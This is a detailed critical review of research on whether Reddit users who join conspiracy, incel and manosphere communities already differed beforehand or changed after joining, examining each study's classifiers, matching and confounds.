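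Averaging could also let a classifier identify heavy users even if they wrote in the same style as everyone else. If a type of word turns up in one comment in 50 for every user, a person with 20 comments has a 67% chance of never having used it, and so of scoring exactly zero. A person with 200 comments has only a 2% chance. On a balanced sample of these two kinds of people, a classifier that labeled every score above zero "heavy user" would be right about 82% of the time, using a single feature that reflects no difference in style. Real users' comment counts vary more than this, so the effect would be less clear-cut, but a random forest with 110 features could combine many weak clues of this kind.

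There is some evidence that r/conspiracy commenters are heavy users. By the researchers' counts, they wrote 24% of comments in the mainstream data. They numbered about 980,000 by the end of 2023. Barbosa and colleagues counted 16.2 million accounts that had posted somewhere on Reddit by the end of 2014, and there must have been many more by 2023, so less than 6% of accounts wrote nearly a quarter of the comments. This comparison is rough because the mainstream data include only people with at least 20 comments in a forum, and r/conspiracy commenters are probably overrepresented among them. Corso and colleagues don't report how much more r/conspiracy commenters wrote than the comparison users.

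Two of the study's results suggest that posting habits can't be the whole explanation. First, people who write a lot are also more likely to end up in r/MensRights at some point, so the same effect should have raised the r/MensRights classifier's score, which was only 0.69. If the effect is about as large for both forums, something else explains most of the difference between r/conspiracy commenters and other people. Second, accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers varied how many of a person's earlier comments they used, whereas a classifier that relied only on posting volume should have done noticeably better or worse.

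The researchers also tried to rule out age, gender and political leaning, which they estimated from the forums each person used. For each mainstream forum, they measured how far its r/conspiracy commenters differed from the forum's typical profile. They found no meaningful correlation between this difference and how much the separate classifier outperformed the single one. Demographics therefore probably don't explain why separate classifiers work better. The test doesn't address the more important possibility that the classifiers reached 0.87 partly by recognising young men. Checking that would require matching r/conspiracy commenters with comparison users of similar age, gender and politics.

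The researchers could easily test directly whether posting habits explain the result. Everyone in the data has at least 20 comments in the forum concerned, so they could pair each r/conspiracy commenter with someone who started posting in the same month, draw exactly 20 comments from each over the same period, and retrain the classifiers. If accuracy stayed near 0.87, volume and entry date would no longer be plausible explanations. My guess is that accuracy would fall somewhat but stay well above chance, given the r/MensRights result.

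### Before and after the first comment

The claim that the community does not radicalise people was based on timing, which is not covered above. Corso and colleagues reported three tests of timing in the June 2025 version of their paper.

The first compared accuracy on what people wrote before and after their first comment in r/conspiracy. Accuracy was 0.87 before and 0.88 after. At face value, this is close to what selection alone predicts.

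But similar accuracy doesn't mean that the same things set members apart in both periods. Suppose that members stand out only for swearing before they join, and only for talking about the government afterwards. A classifier could then score 0.87 in the first period by using swear words and 0.88 in the second by using words about government. To rule this out, one could train the classifier on comments from before joining and test whether it still recognises the same people from their later comments.

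In the second test, the researchers left out everything people had written in the 6 months before their first comment in r/conspiracy, then tried longer gaps of up to 24 months. The classifiers could still distinguish future commenters from other users, which is the basis for the claim that the signal appears years in advance.

This is the best answer the study has to the problem of lurking, or reading a forum without commenting, on which the researchers have no data. If the signal is still there with the last two years removed, reading the forum can explain it only for people who started more than two years before they commented. (They could also have picked up conspiracy theories from YouTube or a friend at any time, and nothing in the Reddit data would show it.)

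The researchers cut short only the future commenters' histories. With the longest gap, someone who first commented in r/conspiracy in 2016 has only comments from 2014 and earlier left, while a comparison user's comments may run to 2023. The classifier could then separate the groups partly by when they were writing. For example, comments from 2020 and 2021 probably contain more words about illness because of the pandemic, so an unusually low illness score might just reflect an early date. The cut also leaves future commenters with fewer comments, which brings back the problem of volume. The test would have been much more convincing with the same cut-off dates for both groups.

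The third test came closest to measuring whether individuals change. The researchers trained a Siamese neural network, which passes two inputs through identical copies of a network and classifies them as the same kind or different. It did no better than chance at distinguishing people's language before their first comment in r/conspiracy from their language afterward.

This is evidence against a large change in how people write in mainstream forums, but there is reason to doubt that the network could have detected a small one. Barbosa and colleagues found that the comments of people who stayed on Reddit dropped abruptly in length at the start and then grew steadily longer, whatever year they had started using the site. Comment length is one of the 110 features, so comments from before and after joining an extreme community should differ slightly, yet the network apparently didn't detect this.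 The difference may have been too small to detect against the differences between people, but then the network would also have missed a small shift towards conspiratorial language. The researchers could have checked by adding words about secrecy or deceit to some of the later comments and seeing how many it took for the network to detect a difference.

The test also covers only mainstream forums. A person could come to believe that the government is poisoning the water and still write about bread as before. This is especially likely if, as the researchers conclude, people adapt to each forum's norms. If r/conspiracy changes people, the change would presumably show first in their beliefs or in what they write about politics.

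### What changed in the published version

Corso and colleagues published the revised paper in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, with a new title and abstract. In the new abstract, they emphasise that r/conspiracy commenters are recognisable in mainstream forums and that no single classifier works well in all of those forums. They do not mention a mindset, radicalisation or predicting who will join.

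| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing tests | Before against after; gaps of 6 to 24 months; Siamese network | Five successive stages before the first comment |
| Role of the community | People do not radicalise through it | Self-selection explains part of why people first take part |
| The mindset | People bring it with them | The researchers cannot prove that these users have it |
| Suggested use | Early warning | Not a justification for removing content or banning users |

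The revised paper does not compare people's language before and after joining, so it does not test whether the community changes its members. The researchers also say they did not explore the direction of the relationship between language and taking part in the forum. They still describe their results as "meaningful support" for the idea that a mindset shows in people's language.

The new timing test divides what people wrote before their first comment in r/conspiracy into five consecutive parts. Accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points between the first part and the last. This increase was small but statistically significant (p = 0.03), yet the researchers see it as evidence of stability and write in their graph's caption that there was no significant shift. A rise of this size is compatible with selection, since most of the difference was there from the start. It would also fit a few people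 drifting towards r/conspiracy as they read it, or conspiracy theories from elsewhere slowly influencing many people. The rise could also come from how the researchers divided the histories of comparison users, who have no first comment in r/conspiracy. The researchers don't explain how they did this.

Politecnico di Milano repeated the older claim in a June 2026 news item, giving the average accuracy as 87% "even years before" people take part in conspiracy communities. In the revised paper, the 87% comes from all of a person's comments in a forum, including those written after the person joined a conspiracy community.

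The revision also changed what Corso and colleagues say about using their method. In 2025 they suggested that the signal could serve as an early warning. In 2026 they warned that others could use similar techniques to guess the politics or psychology of individual users, although they intended their own models for studying populations. Such guesses are uncertain and depend on context, they wrote, and a wrong one could expose someone to unjustified scrutiny or stigma. They were particularly concerned about moderation that targets people for inferred traits rather than harmful behaviour, which they think would probably harm dissenters and minorities most.

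This warning is in some tension with the rest of the paper. In the abstract, the researchers call for "tailored interventions", and in the discussion they recommend detection strategies that take account of each forum's norms, which a moderator could read as advice to build 22 detectors instead of one. The warning fits the evidence better than that advice does, because the classifiers identify people who have commented in a particular forum at least once, and often only once, partly by how much they swear. The researchers also cite evidence that conspiracy theories survive direct suppression and that heavy-handed enforcement can strengthen the beliefs it is meant to discourage.

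## What do other studies find in people's posts before they join?

Other studies of Reddit support Corso and colleagues' finding that people who join extreme communities already differ from other users before they join. But in the studies with the best comparison groups, the differences in language are modest, and the forums people use and the people they talk to seem to matter at least as much. It is harder to say whether the early differences reflect a stable trait or a gradual drift, because the most carefully matched studies did not track people month by month, and the studies that tracked people over time used almost no matching.

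### More about crime, but no more fear

Klein and colleagues compared 15,370 future r/conspiracy commenters with the same number of matched controls, using comments from 2007 to 2015. These future commenters were more committed than most of those Corso and colleagues studied. Each went on to write at least three comments in r/conspiracy and had been active elsewhere on Reddit in each of the six months before the first one. Klein and colleagues matched people on where and when they first posted, and cut off both histories when the future commenter first wrote in r/conspiracy, so differences between the groups can't arise from one group writing in later years than the other.

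The researchers counted words in Empath categories and reported the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Of 91 categories, 75 differed reliably, but only 26 differed by more than 0.2, the researchers' threshold for a substantial difference.

| Category | d (positive means future commenters used these words more) |
|---|---|
| Crime | 0.45 |
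| Stealing | 0.43 |
| Law | 0.38 |
| Negative emotion | 0.24 |
| Sadness | 0.09 |
| Fear | No reliable difference |
| Nervousness | -0.10 |
| Affection | -0.21 |
| Optimism | -0.22 |
| Friends | -0.31 |

Even the largest of these differences is modest. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random future commenter would use crime words more than a random control about 62% of the time (an AUC of 0.62).

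Future commenters wrote more about wrongdoing and power (the government and terrorism categories both scored above 0.35) and less about friends. They did not sound more frightened or noticeably sadder, and they did not use more angry words. Corso and colleagues, however, found that anger helped to identify r/conspiracy commenters in some hobby forums. Klein and colleagues suggest that people who endorse conspiracy theories may seem angry compared with the general population, but not compared with other Reddit users who started in the same place at the same time. It may also be that anger stands out only in quiet forums, and that pooling everything a person wrote hides it.

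Someone who just follows politics would also write a lot about crime, law and government, so Klein and colleagues looked at where people posted. They sorted 1,834 forums into 16 groups by how many users the forums shared. The politics group had 2.4 times as many future r/conspiracy commenters as controls, and the future commenters wrote five times as many comments there. In a cluster that included r/WikiLeaks, r/Anarchism and r/collapse, which is about the end of civilisation, future commenters outnumbered controls by eight to one.

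When the researchers compared people within the same group of forums, many of the differences in language shrank or disappeared. For example, future commenters wrote more about terrorism than controls did overall, but not within the politics forums, where none of the 26 language categories differed reliably. The main exception was a group of very popular forums, such as r/pics and r/funny, where 16 of the 26 differences stayed above 0.2.

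Klein and colleagues conclude that people with a conspiratorial mindset choose forums where they fit in, and stand out only in popular forums. This is plausible, but the popular group also includes r/politics, r/worldnews and r/Libertarian. If future commenters spend their time in r/worldnews while controls prefer r/funny, they will use more words about crime even if both groups would write the same way in the same forum. Corso and colleagues handled this better by training a separate classifier for each forum, and they could still tell the groups apart. Klein and colleagues also found that the differences disappeared in the politics forums, but this may be partly because people wrote less in any one group of forums than on Reddit as a whole, which makes their scores noisier and real differences harder to detect.

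Future commenters also wrote more than controls, with a median of 743 comments compared with 300. Some of this gap comes from the selection rules, which required future commenters to be active up to the end of the period but let controls qualify with any six consecutive months of activity. The gap is probably less of a problem here than in Corso and colleagues' study, because Klein and colleagues combined all of a person's comments before counting words. Writing more therefore makes a person's score less noisy but does not in itself raise or lower it.

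### Contact with existing members

In *What Makes People Join Conspiracy Communities?*, Phadke, Samory and Mitra (2020) did match people on how much they posted. They wanted to know whether a person's social contacts predict joining better than the person's own characteristics do. They studied 56 conspiracy communities, ranging from r/conspiracy to a forum for people who believe the Earth is hollow. They selected these from 657 candidates, keeping those in which two readers both found conspiracy theories in at least five posts.

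About 740,000 people had posted in these 56 communities. Phadke and colleagues kept 30,325 of them, or 4%, mainly by requiring at least two years on Reddit and more posts than the typical member of one of the communities. They matched each of these future members with someone who had never posted in any of the communities, had started using Reddit in the same month and had posted about as much. The two also had similar scores on a scale that measures whether the forums a person uses attract people more like r/conspiracy users or r/science users. The researchers then examined what each pair did in the six months before the future member joined.

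They started with eight individual features: words expressing anger, anxiety and sadness, the positive and negative tone of a person's posts, how much the person stuck to a few forums, and how closely their forums and posts resembled those of conspiracy communities. They then added six groups of social features, based on a theory by the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule. Most of these describe a person's exchanges with "current conspiracists", people who already posted in conspiracy communities more than average.

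| Features in the model | What the added features measure | R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual features only | See above | 0.12 | 64% |
| + Availability | How much of a person's contact is with current members | 0.21 | 71% |
| + Information | Who replies to whom, and how quickly | 0.22 | 72% |
| + Reputation | Members' account age and approval scores | 0.23 | 72% |
| + Emotion | Emotional words in the exchanges, and how well the two sides match | 0.23 | 72% |
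| + Group polarisation | Use of words such as "I", "we" and "they" | 0.24 | 72% |
| + Self-selection | Removed posts, downvotes, and whether the person is posting more or less over time | 0.26 | 73% |

R² measures how well the model fits, with 0 meaning that the features explain nothing. The order in which the researchers added the groups affects how much each appears to contribute, so they also added each group on its own to the individual features. Availability improved the fit by 75%, and the next best group, self-selection, by only 19%. (The name is confusing, because the self-selection features mostly measure whether other users reject someone.)

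The individual features alone gave 64% accuracy, far below the 87% that Corso and colleagues report. The comparison is rough, since Corso and colleagues used 110 measures of language and included comments from after people joined. But we would expect Phadke and colleagues to get lower accuracy if some of the 87% came from differences in posting habits, which they had largely removed by matching.

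The model is a logistic regression, which gives each feature a coefficient. The researchers put all the features on a common scale, so that a larger coefficient means a stronger association with joining when the other features stay the same. These are the main ones from the full model:

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Share of a person's exchanges that are with current members | 1.58 |
| Negative tone | 0.86 |
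| Similarity of posts to conspiracy discussions | 0.61 |
| Share of a person's contacts who are current members | 0.33 |
| Share of posts with more downvotes than upvotes | 0.18 |
| Share of discussion threads that include current members | 0.12 |
| Anxiety | 0.06 |
| Anger | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Sadness | -0.06 |

On average, people in the study had 6% of their exchanges with current members. In the model, a share 5 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) goes with about 4.9 times the odds of being a future member.

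Anger made no detectable difference, as in Klein and colleagues' study. The strong result for negative tone may not contradict this, because the program that measured tone scores words such as "war" and "crime" as negative whatever mood the writer is in. The result may reflect the same preoccupation with wrongdoing that Klein and colleagues found.

### Do people choose this contact?

Contact with members might predict joining because it persuades people. Someone who talks to members hears their theories, gets used to those ideas and perhaps receives an invitation. Of the replies exchanged with current members, future members received a larger share than controls did. Phadke and colleagues say members might have been trying to engage them.

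But contact can also result from selection. For example, someone who already suspects that banks are hiding something might say so in an economics forum. Members of r/conspiracy who see the comment would be more likely to reply to it than to one about interest rates, and its writer would be more likely to reply back. This person would have more contact with members than a matched control, and might later join r/conspiracy, even if none of those conversations changed their mind.

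Several details suggest that selection explains at least part of the result. Exchanging replies with members, which both sides choose to do, had a much larger coefficient than appearing in the same threads, where a person could read members' comments. (The contact features overlap, so the model may not have separated their contributions correctly.) The matching also reduced all of a person's forums to a single number and used only forums from before the six-month window. Two people with the same number could use quite different forums, and one could have moved closer to conspiracy communities during those six months.

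Phadke and colleagues included, as a separate feature, how similar the forums people used during the six months were to the conspiracy communities. Their discussion cites a coefficient of 0.09 as evidence that future members disproportionately used similar forums. But in their results table, 0.09 is the coefficient for sticking to a few forums, while the coefficient for using similar forums is -0.01 and not significant.

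Phadke and colleagues also did not examine whether the exchanges were about conspiracy theories, so some may have been about other subjects. They say the combination of similar posts and frequent contact shows "the hallmarks of the selection process", and acknowledge that they cannot establish causation.

Attanasio and colleagues found that people who joined r/conspiracy at the height of the Epstein publicity tended to stay only briefly, which suggests that exposure alone rarely creates committed members. But glimpsing the forum on Reddit's homepage is a much weaker influence than months of conversation, so the finding doesn't rule out persuasion through repeated contact.

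The finding on rejection is ambiguous in the same way. Future members had more posts removed and more posts with negative scores than controls. Phadke and colleagues suggest that this rejection drives people towards communities that will accept them, and warn that overly rigid moderation could make the problem worse. But people who already write like conspiracy theorists probably attract downvotes for that reason, and might have joined anyway.

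### Rising scores before joining incel forums

The clearest evidence of drift comes from incel forums. Incels ("involuntary celibates") believe they have no chance of a romantic or sexual relationship. Many of their forums are full of hatred towards women, which makes them a more extreme case than r/conspiracy.

Lahnala and colleagues compared 82 people who joined incel forums on Reddit with 100 general Reddit users, using 11 factors they call the "Extremist Eleven". They derived these factors from the similarity between posts and questionnaire statements. Ten months before the first group joined, a model based on the factors could distinguish the groups slightly better than chance, with an AUC above 0.6. Three to four months before joining, the AUC was about 0.9.

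The AUC could rise as the joining date approaches even if nobody changed, so the increase doesn't necessarily show rapid radicalisation. At each point, the researchers averaged each person's scores over all posts since 12 months before that person joined. The average ten months before joining therefore covers about two months of posts, and the average three months before covers about nine. Averages based on more posts are less noisy, which makes a stable difference between the groups easier to detect.

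The scores themselves also rose as people got closer to joining, while general users' scores showed no significant change. A larger number of posts doesn't explain this rise as easily, so it is better evidence of drift than the AUC, though it comes from very few people. With groups of this size, a standard formula gives a margin of error of about 0.08 either way for an AUC of 0.6, and about 0.05 for one of 0.9. The true AUC ten months before joining could therefore be as low as 0.52, barely better than guessing.

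A bigger problem is how the 82 people were selected. Each had to stay active in the incel forums for at least 10 out of 12 consecutive months, and they are a small and unusual minority of the 1,271 forum users whose posts Lahnala and colleagues had collected. People that committed probably stood out more beforehand than those who tried a forum and left. Anyone using such a model to make predictions would have to deal with both kinds of people without knowing who would stay.

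Lahnala and colleagues also did not match the comparison group of general users on when they started, how much they posted or which forums they used. The general users' posts date from 2014 to 2016, whereas the incel forum data run from mid-2016 to 2020. Some of the factors concern nationalism and attitudes towards foreigners, and discussion of those subjects may well have changed over that time.

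Lahnala and colleagues also followed the scores after people joined. On average, the scores levelled off, which the researchers see as a challenge to the idea that extreme communities simply amplify extremism. Their account of this is not entirely consistent, since the caption to their graph describes a plateau while their conclusion says that the traits "increased slightly" after joining. Either way, the average conceals a lot. They describe one user who was mildly anxious and frustrated about dating five months before joining. Three to four months after joining, this person was blaming society and using dehumanising words for women, and by six to ten months their posts had become vengeful and violent. One case can't show how common this is, but a nearly flat average is compatible with some people getting much worse while others calm down. (Phadke, Samory and Mitra (2022), in *Pathways through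 Conspiracy*, examine such differing paths among people who have joined conspiracy discussions.)

The closest thing to a replication is *The Radicalization Pipeline* (Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues, November 2026), which studied 195 people who were active in r/incels before Reddit banned it in 2017. The researchers used software that rates how toxic a comment is, meaning how hateful, aggressive or disrespectful. Before their first activity in r/incels, these people were already more toxic on average than other users of the same forums, and afterwards they became even more toxic. This fits the enhancement model from research on gangs. But hate speech, which the researchers measured separately, became more common in the posts that started discussions and less common in comments.

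Bertani and colleagues also report that a classifier could identify future r/incels users with high accuracy. This result is hard to interpret because the comparison data contain only about two comments per person, compared with more than 2,600 per r/incels user, including comments from both before and after joining. Someone with two comments has had almost no opportunity to use incel slang, for example. The researchers balanced the number of people in each group, but not how much each person wrote. It is somewhat reassuring that measures of activity were less useful to the classifier than other features, but the amount of text affects those features too.

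Their results also cannot confirm the rise that Lahnala and colleagues found, because their analysis combines everything before joining into a single period. The two studies may include some of the same people, since both cover r/incels.

### Predicting activity in banned forums

*Who is at Risk?* (Calikus, De Francisci Morales and Gionis, 2025) covered a much wider range of communities. Its "high-risk" users were active in at least one of 115 forums that Reddit has banned for reasons such as promoting hate or inciting violence. Its "low-risk" users came from r/neutralnews and r/NeutralPolitics, two forums for polite, factual discussion. The researchers divided each person's time on Reddit into consecutive stages and used earlier behaviour to predict whether the person would later post in a banned forum.

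Their best model caught 82% of the high-risk users (its recall), and 62% of the people it labelled high-risk really were (its precision). The published percentages match a final test on 408 people, 109 of them high-risk, in which the model labelled 143 people high-risk and was right about 89. More than a third of its positive results were therefore wrong, even though over a quarter of the people in the test were high-risk, probably a much larger share than on Reddit as a whole.

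(The paper also gives an AUC of 0.82. For all four models that the researchers tested, the reported AUC is the average of the share of high-risk people caught and the share of low-risk people correctly cleared. This is the result one gets by calculating the AUC from yes-or-no answers instead of scores. An AUC calculated from the scores would probably be higher.)

The most useful feature was activity in forums where toxic comments are common, followed by use of forums that link to unreliable news sources. Words expressing anger, hate and nervousness contributed much less. Klein and colleagues and Phadke and colleagues also found that emotional language is a weak clue, and that who people interact with is often a better one.

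But someone already posting in a banned forum during the earlier stage could count as high-risk just for continuing to do so. The measure of toxic company covers every forum a person used, apparently including banned ones, so the model may partly have recognised existing members rather than predicted who would join. The same problem affects the paper's main evidence for drift. The average risk score of high-risk users climbed steadily over time while that of low-risk users stayed about level, but some of the climb could come from existing members becoming more active in extreme communities rather than from people drifting towards them.

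The comparison group also makes the task easier, because people who choose a forum with strict politeness rules probably differ from members of a hate forum in many ways that have little to do with radicalisation. When Calikus and colleagues applied the model to other forums, it gave high risk scores to a substantial number of people in r/politics and r/AskFeminists. They conclude that extreme views can be common even in ordinary communities. The scores could equally be false alarms, and the researchers don't report reading these people's posts to check.

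### A stable trait or a drift?

| Study | Matched on starting date? | Matched on amount of posting? | How it dealt with differences between forums | Change before joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | Yes, within 24 hours | No | Compared people within 16 groups of forums | Not tested for language |
| Phadke and colleagues | Yes, same month | Yes | Matched on one overall score | Tested only for amount of posting |
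| Lahnala and colleagues | No | No | Did not control for them | Scores rose |
| Bertani and colleagues | No | No | Took comparison users from the same forums | Not tested |
| Calikus and colleagues | No | No | Used them to make predictions | Risk scores rose, but some people had already joined |
| Corso and colleagues | No | No | Trained a separate classifier for each forum | Accuracy rose slightly |

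There is good evidence that future members differ from other people before they join. Both studies with carefully matched controls found a difference, and the other studies' weaknesses vary enough that no single flaw is likely to explain all of the results. This counts against pure facilitation, the view that members differ from other people only because they joined.

It is much less clear that the difference is a stable trait. Klein and colleagues combined all the comments that a person wrote before joining, so a habit lasting five years and a change in the final six months could give the same result. They suspect that some people move gradually toward more extreme forums after hearing about them from users of milder ones. In one group of forums about guns and cars, future r/conspiracy commenters were more likely than controls to move through a series of forums in which future commenters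 were increasingly overrepresented, though the numbers were small. Phadke and colleagues looked only at the last six months before joining, which is too short to establish a lasting trait, but they found that future members' posting was already increasing relative to that of controls.

Some of the difference between people who join and people who don't is probably there early, and some develops shortly before they join, in proportions that depend on the community. On r/conspiracy, the accuracy of Corso and colleagues' classifiers rose only slightly before people's first comment, so most of what the classifiers detect was there early on. On incel forums, the rise that Lahnala and colleagues found suggests that much of the difference may develop in the year before people join, at least among those who become committed members. Similarly, in the Denver gang study, boys' offending began to rise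 in the year before they joined.

People may read a forum before they start commenting, so changes in their posts before joining could reflect the forum's influence rather than selection. Researchers could score the posts of Phadke and colleagues' matched pairs month by month, going back two years or more, to see how much of the difference within pairs is long-standing and how much is recent.

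## Do people change once they are exposed to or join such communities?

People's behaviour and language do change. A reply from a member of an extreme community makes someone slightly more likely to post there, and those who join tend to write more about its subject and pick up its jargon. It is much less clear whether their beliefs change, because the Reddit studies are based only on posts, not on surveys of what people believed before and after joining.

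### Replies from members

Phadke and colleagues found that contact with existing members was the best predictor of who would join a conspiracy community, but people partly choose whom they talk to. *Stranger Danger!* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) studied contact that people don't choose, namely a first reply, in an unrelated part of Reddit, from a stranger who belongs to an extreme community. It covered three communities that Reddit has since banned: r/Incels, r/The_Donald (a forum for Donald Trump's supporters that also spread conspiracy theories) and r/GenderCritical (a radical feminist forum hostile to trans women).

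The researchers compared people who received such a reply with people who commented in the same forum in the same week but didn't receive one. They matched the two groups on what the comment said, how active the person had been in the previous eight weeks and how closely the person's usual forums resembled the extreme community. They then checked who posted in that community within the next eight weeks. They repeated the analysis with three ordinary forums for comparison.

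| Forum whose member replied | Increase in the chance of posting there (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| r/Incels | 4.2 |
| r/GenderCritical | 2.4 |
| r/The_Donald | 2.2 |
| r/climatechange | 0.5 (not significant) |
| r/leagueoflegends | 0.5 (not significant) |
| r/NBA | Almost 0 (not significant) |

This is some of the best evidence that exposure matters, because the people who received replies hadn't asked for them. But members choose whom to reply to, and they may notice signs of sympathy that the matching missed. Russo and colleagues tested this by comparing comments that consisted only of the same link, so there was no difference in wording to notice. The effect remained, but at 1.3 percentage points it was smaller than any of the three main results. They also calculated how large a hidden difference would have to be to make the results statistically insignificant. For r/Incels, it would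 have to change the odds of which person in a matched pair gets the reply from even to about 70:30. For r/GenderCritical, a small shift to about 57:43 would be enough.

The effect also depended on where the conversation took place. Replies from r/Incels members had their largest effect in right-leaning forums (15.3 points in one group of these forums). In the most left-leaning forums, such replies made people less likely to post in r/Incels. This suggests that contact mostly influences people who are already receptive, as the enhancement model predicts.

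Toxic replies drew in more people than other replies, by 4 to 6 percentage points. Russo and colleagues treat this as successful recruitment, but they count a single post as joining, and someone an incel just insulted might well go to r/Incels to argue.

Even at face value, these replies explain little of the communities' growth. They account for an estimated 7.2% of newcomers in r/Incels, 3.1% in r/GenderCritical and 2.3% in r/The_Donald.

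### Sudden publicity

The publicity around the financier Jeffrey Epstein introduced the Reddit forum r/conspiracy to many people who had never looked for it. The police arrested Epstein on 6 July 2019, and after he died on 10 August, the forum reached Reddit's homepage. Attanasio and colleagues compared people who first posted on the forum between the arrest and the death with people who first posted in the month after the death. They split each group by whether a person's first post was in a discussion about Epstein.

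| First posted after | First post was about | How long they stayed | Distance from regular members' language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arrest | Epstein | Longest | Smallest |
| The arrest | Something else | Second longest | Largest, but sensitive to the method |
| The death | Epstein | Shorter | In between |
| The death | Something else | Shortest, by a very small margin | In between |

Distance here means how far the embeddings of newcomers' posts were from the average for established members in the same week. The weekly average distances for all four groups were between about 0.66 and 0.74, so the differences in language were modest. At the end of the year, people who arrived after the death were still further from established members than the closest group was, which suggests that posting in the forum for a while does not automatically make people write like its regulars.

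Attanasio and colleagues conclude that publicity brought in people with less interest of their own in conspiracy theories. This is plausible, but the timing of the news could also explain how long people stayed. Epstein's death, five weeks after his arrest, gave everyone who arrived between the two events a reason to come back, while people who arrived after his death had no comparable event.

Some of the "newcomers" may not have been new either. The data begin in January 2019, so someone who had posted in 2018 and then taken a break would apparently count as a newcomer. (The reported group sizes are also puzzling. They add up to about 233,000, which would be nearly a quarter of everyone who had commented in r/conspiracy by the end of 2023. They are probably numbers of posts and not of people.)

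The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the newcomers who wrote most like regulars had adapted or had written that way before. On the day Epstein died, the toxicity of established members' posts fell by 1.14 standard deviations of its usual daily variation, and it stayed lower. They may have been behaving better in front of a larger audience, or moderators may have become stricter. Thousands of people are unlikely to have become less hostile by temperament overnight, so a change in tone may not mean that the person has changed.

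### YouTube recommendations

Researchers have argued for longer about whether YouTube's recommendations led people from mild political videos to extreme ones. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 72 million comments and found that many people who commented on white-nationalist "alt-right" channels had previously commented on milder ones. This shows that people moved between audiences, but not what caused them to move, because people whose views were hardening for other reasons would have left the same pattern of comments.

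Later studies mostly suggested that people watched extreme videos because of existing preferences. *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used the browsing histories of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no evidence that recommendations systematically drove people to far-right videos. The audience for those videos tended to seek out similar content elsewhere on the web. *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) combined browsing data with a survey of 1,181 people. It found that a small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment accounted for most of the viewing of these channels. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and people who didn't subscribe rarely saw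 the channels recommended.

In 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested the recommendations more directly. They gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people, let the accounts follow recommendations, and compared the results with what those people went on to watch. On average, the accounts ended up with less partisan videos than the people did. The heaviest partisan viewers in particular seem to have chosen more partisan videos than the algorithm recommended.

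YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to promote borderline content less, so the two later studies can't show how the older system behaved. All of this research concerns why people watch extreme videos rather than how watching affects them. Viewing data alone can't rule out that people who seek out these videos because of existing resentment become more extreme by watching them.

### Joining the manosphere

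The largest reported changes after joining come from the manosphere, a set of anti-feminist communities that includes incels, pick-up artists and some men's rights activists. *Making a Radical Misogynist* (Habib, Srinivasan and Nithyanand, 2022) studied about 12,700 Reddit users who had written at least 20 posts or comments about feminism, for or against it. It matched each person who joined one of 50 manosphere forums with someone who never did but whose language had followed a similar course until then. It then compared the pair's average scores after the joining date.

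| What the researchers measured | Joiners compared with matched controls |
|---|---|
| Share of posts mentioning terms related to feminism | +65% |
| Share of toxic posts | +24% |
| Anger words | +19% |
| Words such as "they" | +11% |
| Words about power | +7% |
| Share of posts with a negative tone | +6.5% |
| Words expressing grievance | +4% |
| Words such as "we" | -3% |

(These are relative differences. If 5% of a control's posts were toxic, a figure 24% higher would be 6.2%.)

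At face value, this is strong evidence of socialisation, because the joiners and controls had similar scores beforehand. But the researchers scored everything a person wrote, apparently including posts in the manosphere itself. Suppose someone writes 100 comments a month, 10 of them about feminism, then joins a manosphere forum and adds 10 comments there, 8 of which mention feminism. Even if their comments elsewhere don't change, the share that mention feminism rises from 10% to 16.4%, an increase of 64%. Toxicity and anger scores could rise in the same way if people in these forums write more aggressively than people elsewhere.

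Habib and colleagues also report that contact with the manosphere's most prominent members increased warning signs even in posts outside the manosphere. Where people posted is a weaker explanation for this finding, but prominent members may tend to attract people who are already changing.

The matching has a similar weakness. The researchers matched people on one measure at a time using dynamic time warping, which can treat two histories as similar even if the same changes happened at different times. Someone whose anger had just begun to rise might therefore be matched with a control whose anger had risen a year earlier and since levelled off. If a bad break-up made the first person both angrier and more interested in the manosphere, their rising anger would look like an effect of the forum even though it began before they joined.

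Joiners' use of words such as "we" fell slightly. Habib and colleagues had treated more frequent use of "we" as a sign that someone identifies with a group, so we would expect it to rise if the manosphere gave people a new collective identity. Instead, joiners talked more about the people they opposed.

### Learning how a forum talks

People can also adopt a community's vocabulary without adopting any ideology. In *No Country for Old Members* (2013), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues studied two beer review sites. They compared members' language with the community's, not with that of people who never joined. According to *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of research on language and society, newcomers first move towards the community's way of writing, then stop adapting while the community's language keeps changing. People typically stopped adapting about a third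 of the way through their membership, whether they stayed for one year or ten, according to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a blog post about the study.

If beer drinkers do this, a person who starts using incel slang may just be learning how to take part in the conversation. The slang shows involvement and may come with new beliefs, but it isn't good evidence of them by itself.

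This affects how to read *Pathways through Conspiracy*, in which Phadke and colleagues followed 36,314 people after their first comment in r/conspiracy. Everyone in the study wrote at least 20 comments there over at least a year, so they were much more committed than most people in Corso and colleagues' data. The researchers divided each person's later Reddit comments into ten equal parts and grouped people by whether the share in conspiracy-related forums stayed high, rose, fell or stayed low.

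Within those forums, people in the rising and steadily high groups came to use more insider language, measured as the share of their words that came from a list of 1,000 terms typical of each forum. That share rose by about 5 percentage points from the first part to the last in the rising group and by nearly 4 points in the steadily high group. It fell by nearly 4 points in the falling group.

The study sorted people by what they went on to do, so it is not surprising that those who became more involved also sounded more involved. It also had no comparison group of people who never joined. The results describe how deepening involvement looks, but they don't show what caused it.

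A more informative finding from the same study is that people in the rising group moved towards forums that discuss every kind of conspiracy theory. Phadke and colleagues take this as a sign that a general conspiratorial worldview can develop over time. If they are right, the mindset is partly a result of taking part, which would seriously weaken the idea that people simply bring it with them. But they inferred this from the forums people used, and someone could move to a broader forum because it is livelier.

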